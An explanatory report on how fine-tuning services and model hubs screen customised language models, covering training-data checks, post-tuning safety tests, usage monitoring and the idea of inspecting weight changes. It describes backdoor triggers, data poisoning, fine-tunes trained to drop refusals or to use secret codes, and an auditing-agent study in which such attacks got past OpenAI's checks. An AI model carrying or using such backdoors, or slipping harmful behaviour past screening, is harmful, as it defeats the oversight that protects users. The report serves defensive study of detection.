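# How fine-tuning services and model hubs screen modified AI models, and what checking the weights could add

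## What a fine-tune is, and who can inspect it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a small set of new examples, usually to make it better at one job or to give its answers a particular style. The resulting model is called a fine-tune, and the model it started from is called the base model. A company that wants a customised language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can send sample questions and answers to a fine-tuning service, which trains the model and usually runs it for the customer. Or it can download a stranger's modified model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download model files.

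A fine-tune may behave differently from its base, including in ways that the base model's developer worked to prevent. Services and hubs therefore screen fine-tunes, but each can screen only what it has. One company has the training examples, another has the log of what users typed, and some have only the model files. Whether anyone can judge a fine-tune from the numbers in its files matters a lot to that last group.

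### Weights, and what training does to them

Those numbers are the model's weights. There are billions of them, arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. To produce text, the software turns the input into numbers, multiplies those through one matrix after another, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training sets the weights. The software runs the model on an example, compares the prediction with the text that should have come next, and calculates how changing each weight would change the error (the gradient). Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error and takes the next example. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from weights that already work and uses examples the customer chooses.

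Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers almost direct control of these steps. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer's own code calls four functions, one each to generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the training state. Most services hide these steps from the customer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a procedure in which the customer uploads a file of prompts with the desired answers, picks a base model and starts a job. OpenAI then updates the weights and returns an ID, which the customer puts in its requests to use the new model.

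The training file can be very small. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. A set of examples that noticeably changes a model may be short enough for one person to read in one sitting.

Write W0 for one weight matrix of the base model and W1 for the same matrix after fine-tuning. The weight change is the difference, entry by entry:

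ΔW = W1 − W0

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size, has 16,777,216 weights, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. The subtraction is simple, but it requires the right base model. With the wrong one, ΔW includes the differences between the two base models as well as the effect of the fine-tuning.

### Full fine-tunes and LoRA adapters

In a full fine-tune, all or nearly all of the weights may change. This takes a lot of memory, because the software has to keep a gradient, and usually some further numbers, for every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheaper method. It leaves W0 alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight change:

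ΔW = BA

The fine-tuned model then uses W0 + BA in place of W0. Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed constant, which changes nothing important. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. The pair, stored as a separate file, is called a LoRA adapter.

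Using fewer numbers limits the changes an adapter can make, as a small example shows. Let B be the single column (1, 2, 3) and A the single row (4, 0, 1). Their product is a 3 by 3 matrix with the rows (4, 0, 1), (8, 0, 2) and (12, 0, 3). Six numbers have produced nine, but every row is a multiple of the same row, which is what rank 1 means. A rank-16 adapter adds up 16 such matrices, so it can change every entry of a large matrix, but in only 16 independent ways.

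An adapter is convenient to inspect because its file contains the weight change, which an inspector can compute by multiplying B by A, without the base weights. The individual numbers in B and A mean little, however, because doubling everything in B and halving everything in A leaves the product unchanged, so it makes sense to check the product. Not every LoRA fine-tune is published as an adapter. Its maker can also add BA to the base weights and publish the sum as an ordinary full-size model, in which case the inspector needs the base weights, W0, to recover the change.

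Adapters are common in commercial services. Tinker uses LoRA to save memory when it trains models for many customers in parallel, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*. Google Cloud lets Gemini customers choose an "adapter size" and advises that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time.

### Three routes from training to use

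An inspector's access depends on how the fine-tune reaches its users. In the most closed arrangement, one provider trains and serves the model, and the customer never receives the weights. A customer may instead train a model elsewhere and bring the files to a host that runs it. The maker may also upload the files to a public hub for others to download.

| Route | Training data | Base weights | Changed weights | Means to run the model | Record of its use |
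|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and served by a closed provider | Customer; the provider's systems read it for training | Provider, or the developer whose model it offers | Provider | Provider; the customer can only send requests | Provider; the customer has its own requests and answers |
| Trained elsewhere and brought to a host | Customer | Usually anyone, because the base is usually a public model | Customer and host | Customer and host | Host and customer, for use on that host |
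| Uploaded to a public hub | Uploader, unless they publish it | Usually anyone | Anyone | Anyone with enough hardware | Each user for their own use; nobody for the whole |

In practice, the table's "provider" can be two companies. The clearest case is Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from many developers. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* describes an arrangement in which the customer keeps the training files in its own storage, AWS controls the storage that holds the finished fine-tune, and the base model's developer controls the base. The customer can also encrypt the fine-tune with its own key and decide which accounts may use it, so the company storing the files is not necessarily free to examine them. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) promised buyers that their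 training data would stay inside their own AWS environment, which suggests that Anthropic did not see what data customers were using to train its model.

AWS also hosts models that customers have fine-tuned elsewhere, through its Custom Model Import feature. The uploaded files don't include the training examples, so a host that wants to know about them has to rely on what the customer says.

Thinking Machines Lab put the full weights of its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling on the model hub Hugging Face in July 2026 so that "people can make it their own" (*Inkling*, 2026). Two weeks later, the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) described such releases as irreversible and open to bad actors along with everyone else. The same is true of a fine-tune of Inkling that somebody uploads, because the hub can delete its page but not the copies people have downloaded.

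A fine-tune can also change routes. Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, appeared on Tinker on November 5, 2026, with closed weights. Customers could fine-tune it immediately but could download their results only after the company released the base weights, which it planned to do a week later, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). After such a release, the owner of a fine-tune that only the provider could previously run can download it and take it to any host or hub, with its weights unchanged. The original provider's monitoring doesn't cover its use there.

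### What can go wrong

The crudest danger, unrelated to how the model answers, is malicious code in the file. Pickle, a common Python format for saving data, can store arbitrary program objects, and opening a hostile pickle file can run an attacker's code on the machine. AWS strongly recommends that customers who import models instead use safetensors, a format that stores only grids of numbers and cannot run code.

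A fine-tune in a clean file may still help with harmful requests. Developers train their models to refuse requests for things like weapon-making instructions, but a customer can deliberately train a model to stop refusing. Because of this risk, before releasing Inkling's weights, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned the model to bring out the worst capabilities it could.

A backdoor is harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until the prompt includes a certain phrase, and then insert a security hole. A tester who does not know the phrase sees a normal model. The customer may not have planted the backdoor, since someone else may have slipped bad examples into the customer's training data, a risk that AWS lists as data poisoning.

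Finally, a fine-tune can lose safety by accident. Suppose a firm trains a model on thousands of polite answers about parcel deliveries. The training rewards only matching those examples, none of which calls for a refusal, so the weights behind the model's refusals may shift along with the rest. Anthropic told Bedrock customers in 2024 that its fine-tuning technique preserved the low risk of harmful outputs in its Claude 3 models. To show that fine-tuning was useful, it reported that accuracy at moderating forum comments rose from 81.5% to 99.6%, but it gave no figure for the safety claim.

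The forum example also shows why training data can mislead. A model needs examples of insults and threats to learn to spot them, so the data set for this harmless project contains abusive text. The parcel firm's model may end up less safe than the forum's, even though its training data contains nothing objectionable.

### Judging a fine-tune by its weights

In a weight-only check, an inspector assesses a fine-tune from its weights and those of its base, without using the training data or running the fine-tune on text. The inspector computes the difference in weights, ΔW, and looks in it for signs of what the training did, for instance by breaking it down into its strongest directions. Because the model never generates an answer, the check is separate from the tests and monitoring that providers already run. It is also separate from a file scan, which searches for malicious code and does not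 test behaviour.

The table shows who would want to check the weights. On every route, someone has the changed weights, but the training data usually stays with whoever did the training. A host that imports a model, a hub that receives uploads from strangers and a company about to download one of those uploads all lack that data. They could run the model on test prompts, but they would have to think of the right ones, and with a backdoor they probably won't. The weights contain whatever produces the backdoor, whether or not the inspector knows the trigger. Even a closed provider that can read the training data might want to check the weights too, because data that looks harmless can still produce bad results.

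This does not show that the check works. The cause of a behaviour is somewhere among several billion numbers, but people may not be able to find it, and a harmful change might look much like a harmless one. The check also requires access to the weights. An outsider who can only send requests to a closed provider's fine-tune has neither W1 nor W0, so they cannot run it.

### Who offers fine-tuning now

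OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it closed the platform to organizations that had never fine-tuned a model there, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. On July 2 it did the same for organizations that had not used a fine-tune in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tunes keep running until their base models retire. OpenAI set October 23, 2026, as the end date for fine-tunes of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

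Customers can fine-tune the same models for somewhat longer through Microsoft, which sells them through its own cloud. Under Microsoft's mid-2026 retirement schedule, existing customers could train the GPT-4.1 family until at least April 14, 2027, while everyone else could do so only until the base models retired on October 14, 2026. In May 2026, Microsoft also listed reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, as available for the newer GPT-5, with restricted access.

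Customers can no longer fine-tune Claude on Amazon Bedrock, as far as AWS's documents show. Anthropic opened fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku there as a preview in July 2024. It became generally available that November, when Bedrock was the only managed service that offered fine-tuning of a Claude model, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS's undated *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Claude 3 Haiku, but no other Claude model, and only in one region, Oregon. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model entered "Legacy" status there on March 10, 2026, which rules out new fine-tuning jobs, and left the service on September 10. The seven Llama models from Meta on the fine-tuning list no longer accept new jobs either. Four left the service in July, and the other three entered Legacy status on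 September 30 and stay available until March 2027. That leaves only Amazon's own models open to new fine-tuning jobs, unless AWS has added others since.

Google still offers the service for Gemini, and the customer gets an address to send requests to. The worked example in Google Cloud's guide uses Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The growth is in services that fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker started as a private beta in October 2025 and dropped its waiting list that December. By October 2026 the company had added more than 20 models to the original 14, from developers including Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI (its open GPT-OSS models), with sizes from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. Microsoft has also added open models such as Qwen3 32B to its service. These offerings don't measure how many fine-tunes people make on each service. Still, a new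 customer at the end of 2026 has fewer closed models to choose from than two years earlier and many more open ones. Customers can often download their fine-tunes of open models too.

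## Screening the training data before a fine-tune starts

A company that trains a model for a customer receives the customer's examples first, so it can check them before training starts. In data screening, software scores each example for several kinds of harm and compares the scores with a threshold. The training job then either runs or fails with an error message. Stopping a job at this stage can prevent a harmful model from being created, but the provider has to judge the model by its training data before it can test the model itself.

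### Microsoft's procedure

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how Microsoft checks the safety of OpenAI models that customers fine-tune in its cloud. The guide is undated but clearly old, because it lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 as the most advanced models open to fine-tuning, and Microsoft has since added the GPT-4.1 family and GPT-5. Details of the procedure may have changed too.

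The customer uploads a text file with one example per line. An example is usually a short conversation containing instructions, a question and the answer the model should learn to give. Software first checks the format. Microsoft requires a particular text encoding, a file smaller than 512 MB and at least ten examples. These requirements do not screen for harmful content.

The harm check runs automatically during data import. It covers four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level in any of them, the job fails. The customer receives a message with a list of the categories and a request to fix the data and try again. Microsoft does not charge for the failed job.

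Real error messages can be more specific than the sample in the guide. Ayala (2025) quoted one in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). It counted 70 hits for violence and had a space for the line numbers, so the check evidently works line by line. The message was about the validation file, a separate set of examples that the service uses to measure progress and doesn't train on. Microsoft apparently screens this file as well as the training file.

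Ayala's organization needed the violent examples to build a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft had already allowed the organization to change the content filters on models it deployed, but that permission made no difference to the training data check. According to the guide, Microsoft sets the thresholds in advance for the filters that evaluate the finished model. Customers cannot modify these thresholds, and their own filter settings have no effect on them. The guide doesn't repeat this for the training data, but Ayala's failed job suggests that the data check is just as rigid.

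Fixing the limit makes sense, because a customer who wanted to train a harmful model could otherwise loosen it. But it also creates difficulties for people with a legitimate use for unpleasant text, such as anyone building a forum-moderation model like the one in Anthropic's example. A line containing a threat may well get the same violence score whether the customer wants a model that writes threats or one that detects them.

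Microsoft also limits what it keeps. The evaluations run in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's other resources. They don't store the training data and keep only the decision on whether the finished model may be deployed. According to Microsoft's data-privacy documentation, last revised in October 2025, the uploaded training files stay encrypted in the customer's own cloud storage until the customer deletes them. If a fine-tune turns out to be harmful a year later, an investigator may therefore find neither the training file nor its scores. The 2025 documentation covers the safety test of the finished model but doesn't mention the data check, so it is unclear whether the check still runs as the older guide describes.

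### What OpenAI, Amazon and Google describe

OpenAI also rejects training files, with an error message that many customers have posted on its developer forum. According to the version in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, either the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or it is an attempt to create model outputs that violate them. If the wording is accurate, OpenAI tolerates some violating examples and makes some judgement about what the file as a whole is meant to achieve. Customers can't tell from the message how many violating examples are allowed or which reason applies.

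The rules for images go beyond harmful content. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, forum users concluded from OpenAI's content moderation policy that training images may not show human faces, which would rule out one user's idea for a classifier of happy and sad expressions. One user explained that the service downloads the image for each line of the training file and runs it through moderation. If the download fails, the customer gets the same ambiguous message as for a forbidden image.

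Amazon's documents are harder to interpret. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error for jobs that automated tests flag as containing materials "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms." AWS advises customers to make sure their training data complies with Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if the error persists. The page gives no categories or thresholds.

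These tests may not read the training file. AWS warns in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it may bill customers for failed fine-tuning jobs if its tests find model responses that are inconsistent with a developer's terms. That sounds like a test of the trained model, which would explain the bill, because the training has already taken place by then. AWS may also test the training file.

The error message may also be obsolete, because Bedrock no longer accepts new fine-tuning jobs for Claude. Neither document describes a harm check on training files for Amazon's own models, the ones Bedrock customers can still fine-tune. A draft guide for Amazon's European cloud, AWS's *Monitor your model customization job* (2026), divides a job into validation, data processing and training. Either of the first two stages could include a harm check, but their names don't make clear whether one does. AWS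 advises organizations that let their staff customize models to set up alerts for security risks in the training files, such as sensitive information and jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get a model past its safety training). This advice leaves at least part of the screening to the customer.

Google Cloud's instructions for tuning Gemini don't mention checking the training examples for harmful content. The customer chooses a base model and settings, uploads a data set or selects one already in storage, and starts the job. Google Cloud's *Tuning API*, the reference for tuning in code, doesn't mention a check either. Google's overview of safety tools for Gemini covers filters for prompts and responses but doesn't mention tuning data. Google may still screen the files, since a provider has some reason not to publish the details of a check that people might try to get around. But a customer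 or regulator can't tell from these documents whether it does.

### Complaints about rejected files

OpenAI offers a public moderation tool that scores text for harmful content, and customers use it to test their training files before uploading them. Many have found that this doesn't work. The details below come from users' reports, and the data sets involved are not public.

The customer who started the *Public Moderation API Passed* thread ran every example through the moderation API and reported both that it flagged none and that it flagged hardly any. OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe. The user who posted *Fine-tuning blocked* looked for examples scoring above 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, an extremely strict limit, and found none. OpenAI rejected that file for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted it for GPT-3.5. If the report is right, the check or its threshold depends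 on the base model.

Others describe screening results that seem to change. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer complained that OpenAI was blocking nearly all of their jobs, even though all the data had been accepted in earlier ones. A contributor to *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* said OpenAI had accepted some examples that the public tool had flagged. Another contributor there reported that a job sometimes ran on one subset of the data and failed on another.

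Customers also have trouble finding out what to fix. One user complained in *Fine tuning is almost impossible* that the error message doesn't identify the offending line. The user had resorted to copying each example ten times into its own file, presumably because OpenAI requires at least ten examples, and uploading the files to see which failed.

Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported the same mismatch at Microsoft, which had rejected a GPT-4o training file for violence. Cohen then tried to clean the file with OpenAI's tool, also using a threshold of 0.001, but it flagged nothing. This is less surprising than the complaints about OpenAI, because two companies can set different standards.

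These reports don't show how often the checks go wrong, because people whose files pass have no reason to post, and some of the rejected files may have broken a rule. A file can pass the public tool line by line and still be rejected for good reason if the provider also considers the purpose of the whole data set. The reports support only the narrower conclusions that the public tool is a poor predictor of OpenAI's decision and that customers can't tell a correct rejection from a mistaken one.

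Software that checks a file line by line will inevitably reject some clean files. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless example in 200, and that its mistakes are independent. In a clean file of 1,000 examples, it will flag about five. The chance that it flags none is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%, so a provider that rejected every file with a single flag would reject more than 99% of clean files of that size. Allowing up to ten flags would reduce that to a little over 1%, but would also let through files with a few harmful examples. These numbers are invented, but any provider that screens this way faces the same trade-off, which may be why OpenAI's message refers to "too many" bad examples.

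### What the examples don't show

Missed harms are harder to notice than rejections, because rejected customers complain and nobody gets an error message when the screening misses something. A check built on four categories will not find a harm outside them, but adding categories could fix that. A more basic problem is that a set of examples can look harmless and still produce a harmful model. Even a good classifier has nothing to flag in such a set if it scores each line separately. An auditor who reads the whole data set is more likely to catch the problem, and researchers have built AI agents to do this, but some of the evidence may only appear when someone tests the finished model.

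Sometimes the training file contains only part of what will shape the model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader that assigns a numerical reward to each of the model's answers. The service generates several answers to each prompt, scores them, and updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts alone do not show which answers will score well, so a provider that wants to know what the customer is teaching the model must also examine the grader.

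With Tinker, the customer's own code controls the training step by step, so the provider may not have a complete file to score before the first update. A provider could screen the examples as they arrive, but by the time a worrying pattern emerged, the model would already have learned from some of the examples behind it.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when nobody intends it to. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* presented the problem to policymakers. Qi's team took two models trained to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, and fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public collections of everyday instructions and answers.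 Both models then complied with harmful requests more often than before. There was no bad intent to detect in this case, though the effect was smaller than when the team deliberately trained the models on harmful examples.

Those models are now several generations old. Developers have had three years to make refusals more durable, so the 2023 measurements are a poor guide to how much safety a current model loses. The problem remains, though, because training on ordinary examples still doesn't directly reward a model for refusing.

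Stricter screening would not help here. The parcel firm's thousands of polite answers about deliveries would score close to zero in every harm category. A provider that lowered its threshold would turn away more people building threat detectors but still accept the parcel data, as it should, because the data is harmless. Whether the firm's model has become less safe depends on the base model and the training settings as well as the examples, and a provider can only find out by examining the fine-tuned model.

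### When there is no training file

All of this applies only when the company doing the screening also does the training. A host that imports a finished model, or a hub that receives an upload, has no training examples to score.

The host or hub could ask for the training data, which some uploaders publish and some customers might share privately. But a dishonest customer could hand over a harmless file that had nothing to do with the model. To check that a file produced the weights, the host would have to repeat the training with the same base model and settings and compare the results. This is expensive for a large model, and even with the right data and settings, the repeat may not reproduce the weights exactly.

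## Testing the fine-tuned model and watching its use

Once training is over, a provider can test how the model behaves instead of guessing from the training examples. In a post-tuning safety test, software sends the fine-tuned model a batch of prompts, scores the answers for harm, and blocks the model if too many are harmful. Such a test could catch the parcel firm's model, which may have become less safe even though nothing was wrong with its training data.

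### OpenAI's 13 categories

OpenAI scores each new fine-tune in 13 categories. Most are standard in content moderation, such as violence, hate, threats, sexual content and instructions for self-harm. The "illicit" category covers advice on committing illegal acts, with "how to shoplift" as the example. Four others are less clear because OpenAI defines them circularly, by its own rules. "Advice" means advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI defines propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data in the same way.

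OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each category in advance. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. The customer can view the results on the job's page or retrieve them with code. OpenAI suggests using the results to decide what to add to the training data, and also recommends that customers run their own tests.

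Adding the right training data may be difficult, because a customer who wants to teach a model to refuse harmful requests has to put some of those requests in the training file. A contributor to the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* warned that OpenAI's initial scan can reject a file for containing them.

The thread also contains an event log from February 2026. Training took about 47 minutes, and the safety test started in the same second the finished model appeared. The test, or at least part of it, is labeled "refusals_v3", so OpenAI presumably sends the model requests it should refuse and counts how often it refuses.

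### Microsoft's verdict and Amazon's warning

Microsoft tests a fine-tuned model by simulating a conversation with it, as it also does with base models. It scores the answers in the same four categories as the training data. If harmful answers exceed "an acceptable rate" in any category, the customer can't deploy the model, gets a message naming the category, and isn't charged for the training. Microsoft doesn't say how long the simulated conversation is. If it has several turns, the test might catch a model that gives harmful answers only after some persuasion.

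Microsoft keeps only the pass or fail result, so a model that barely passed looks the same in the log as one that gave no harmful answers.

Amazon has published much less about its test. In April 2026, AWS was still warning Bedrock customers that they might have to pay for fine-tuning jobs that failed it. By October, AWS had rewritten the abuse detection page in the documentation for its European cloud, leaving out failed fine-tuning jobs and fine-tuned models. But in August, AWS still listed the error message for failing the test in its troubleshooting guide for the same cloud. Amazon may have stopped testing when Claude fine-tuning ended, or it may only have stopped describing the tests.

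OpenAI's test is the best documented of the three, with more than three times as many categories as Microsoft's and results that customers can inspect. But it will soon be little used, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. Microsoft expected to be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April 2026, so customers who continue fine-tuning OpenAI's models will increasingly have them screened by Microsoft's test instead.

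None of the three companies publishes its test prompts, the number of prompts or the pass thresholds. They don't publish error rates either, so an outsider can't tell how many harmful models pass or how many harmless ones fail. Keeping the prompts secret is reasonable, because a customer who knew them could train a model to refuse only those. But error rates would be of little use to an attacker and would help everyone else judge how far to trust the test.

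### Harmless models that fail

OpenAI's customers have reported safety-test failures that seem to have little to do with their models. In October 2025, the user who started *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans, and the model failed the test. The user then repeated an earlier job whose model had passed, with the same data, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and the new model failed.

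A reply in the thread said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Users in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* got nearly the same reply, but their problem was that the test itself had crashed, in categories including hate, sexual content and illicit advice. So the unchanged data may have failed because the test malfunctioned rather than because the standard became stricter. The update doesn't seem to have fully fixed the problem, since one user reported the crash again afterwards.

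The job in the February 2026 log ended the same way. OpenAI's system attempted the test three times over more than 40 minutes, recorded an "internal error" and marked the whole job as failed. Other customers described the same failure with completely different data sets, at least one of them "very benign". *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* reports that the failure returned later in the year and ended two GPT-4.1 nano jobs and one GPT-4o mini job. The customer who ran those jobs noted that February's problem had gone away without an official explanation, and asked whether a model that existed before the test crashed was usable.

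OpenAI evidently treats a test that can't finish as one the model has failed. This is safer, but customers may waste time changing data that was fine. As with the complaints about rejected training files, the threads don't show how often this happens.

A test that works perfectly can also give different verdicts on the same model, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a hypothetical provider tests 100 prompts in a category and allows up to five bad answers. A model that gives a bad answer 4% of the time should pass, but by chance it will exceed the limit in about one run in five. Any model close to a threshold has this problem, and customers who don't know the threshold can't tell how close their model is.

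### Why test prompts miss a backdoor

A test can find a backdoor only if one of the prompts happens to include the trigger. Let q be the probability that a random test prompt contains the trigger. One prompt misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of hitting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in a million and the provider sends 10,000 prompts, the chance is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the provider would need about three million prompts.

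One in a million overestimates the chance of hitting a carefully chosen trigger. An attacker could use any of about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters. A trigger can also be more ordinary, such as a topic or a year, which a tester is more likely to hit. But ordinary users are also more likely to hit it, so the attacker risks discovery.

The formula also assumes new prompts each time. If a provider always uses the same list, running it again won't find a trigger that the list doesn't contain.

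Even if a test prompt happened to set off the trigger, that would probably not block the model. OpenAI and Microsoft block a model when the proportion of bad answers is too high, and one terrible answer among thousands of good ones is well within any plausible limit. Some bad answers may not count at all. If the trigger makes a coding assistant insert a security hole, the answer contains no hate, violence or sexual content, and neither company lists insecure code as a category.

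A tester who knew the trigger would need only a few prompts. The provider of a fine-tuning service has the training data, which is the obvious place to look for the trigger.

### An agent that reads the data and questions the model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this job to an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools over many steps. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training examples, ask for a summary of the whole training file, and run its own code. It could also send the same question to the base model and the fine-tune and compare their answers, which is an alternative to comparing their weights. It could run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to an attack it suspected, for instance by adding a possible trigger to every request. Finally, it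 gave the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

The team tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tunes, all based on published attacks:

- Two had learned from harmless examples that came with a special instruction. When a user later repeats the instruction, the model answers harmful requests.
- Two had learned a secret code, so that a harmful request and its answer look like gibberish in one case and bad poetry in the other.
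- One had ten bad examples hidden among 990 ordinary ones.
- Two had learned to write insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations as well. One of the two did so only after a trigger.
- One had learned from nothing but lists of numbers written by a badly behaved model, whose tendencies can spread this way.

The five benign fine-tunes included difficult cases. One used texts in Kashmiri, a language with little training material, and another used insecure code written for teaching. The other three used the Alpaca collection of everyday instructions, a set of helpful answers called HelpSteer, and data on proteins and disease.

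The team had made all of these models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose safety measures stopped none of the eight attacks. This shows that published attacks could get past OpenAI's checks in 2025, but it doesn't give the checks' error rate, because the team chose attacks known to be hard to detect. OpenAI's public moderation tool also missed all ten bad examples hidden among 990 ordinary ones, though it flagged more than a tenth of HelpSteer, the source of the ordinary ones.

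With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. With all its tools, and at a threshold that flagged 1% of the audits of benign models, it flagged 56.2% of the audits of harmful models.

| Tools available to the agent | Harmful audits flagged at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
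| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adaptable benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus summaries and its own code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent flagged about a fifth of the harmful audits when it had only the standard benchmark, which is the closest thing here to the tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe. It flagged more than twice that share when it had both the training data and a benchmark it could adapt.

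The audit transcripts show why the combination works. The agent worked out one of the secret codes from three training examples, then used it to ask how to make a bomb. The base model failed to interpret the question, but the fine-tuned model replied with coded instructions, which the agent decoded. In the backdoor case, the agent found the trigger in the data and confirmed that the model stopped following its safety training when a prompt began with the trigger.

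The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false positive in 100 benign audits, a rate of 1%. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false positive would have cut detection to 6.2%. Giving the agent summaries of the data appears to reduce detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and letting it run code appears to raise it to 56.2%. These swings are probably due more to a few high scores for benign models moving the threshold than to the tools. The last three rows of the 5% column are within three points of each other, so that column is probably a better guide to which tools help.

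Some of the false positives were also partly right. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. The agent could also find small losses of safety in other benign models, which Qi's team had shown ordinary fine-tuning can cause. Egler and colleagues counted such flags as errors because they wanted to catch attackers. A provider that wanted to catch unsafe models, whoever made them, might find the flags useful.

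Repeating the audit helped a lot. When a second-level agent reviewed ten audits and then investigated on its own, it flagged 49.4% of the harmful models' audits with no false positives, using only the training data and questions to the models. A single audit with those tools flagged 5.6%. Each single audit cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average, so a provider could afford to run ten.

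Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model, and an agent built on a current one would probably do better. Attackers can adapt too, and could use codes the agent can't read or add text to the training data to tell it that everything is harmless. The team's attempts to distract the agent failed, but they thought a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

The agent's main limitation is that it needs the training data. A host that receives a finished model can question it and run a standard benchmark (the first two rows of the table). With questions alone, the agent flagged 1.4% of the harmful audits at the 1% threshold, hardly more than it would have by chance.

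### Monitoring a model in use

A provider that runs the fine-tuned model for its customer can keep checking it after deployment. Monitoring has an advantage over testing because it covers real prompts. A tester may never guess a backdoor's trigger, but an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor.

On Amazon Bedrock, software classifies prompts and answers by type of harm and gives each classification a confidence level. According to AWS's April 2026 description of the process, it "may" do this for models that customers have fine-tuned on Bedrock. AWS then searches the results for repeated violations. If it finds any, it can email the account holder to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend access if the customer doesn't reply or won't comply. At that time, the process was fully automatic and no human read the prompts or answers. Bedrock didn't store them either, so AWS could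 detect patterns only from the classifications and confidence levels.

Amazon has since tightened this for the strongest models from other companies. By October 2026, AWS was keeping all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with some temporary exemptions, and its staff could review what the classifiers flagged. It also kept flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models. None of these models is on Bedrock's list of models for fine-tuning, so this retention doesn't cover customers' fine-tuned models.

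Customers can also modify Amazon's own Nova models through a programme called Nova Forge and run them on SageMaker, another Amazon service. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes the same classifiers, search for patterns and possible suspension. It adds that AWS may bill the customer for a "failed inference job" if automated tests find answers that break its terms. Inference means running a model to get answers, so these tests appear to happen while the model is in use rather than before deployment.

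Microsoft filters the prompts and answers of both fine-tuned and base models. A separate system searches for signs of repeated abuse and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review, first by an AI model and then, if necessary, by a person. Some customers can opt out of human review, but the automatic review may continue. Microsoft can slow down or suspend an account for severe or repeated abuse.

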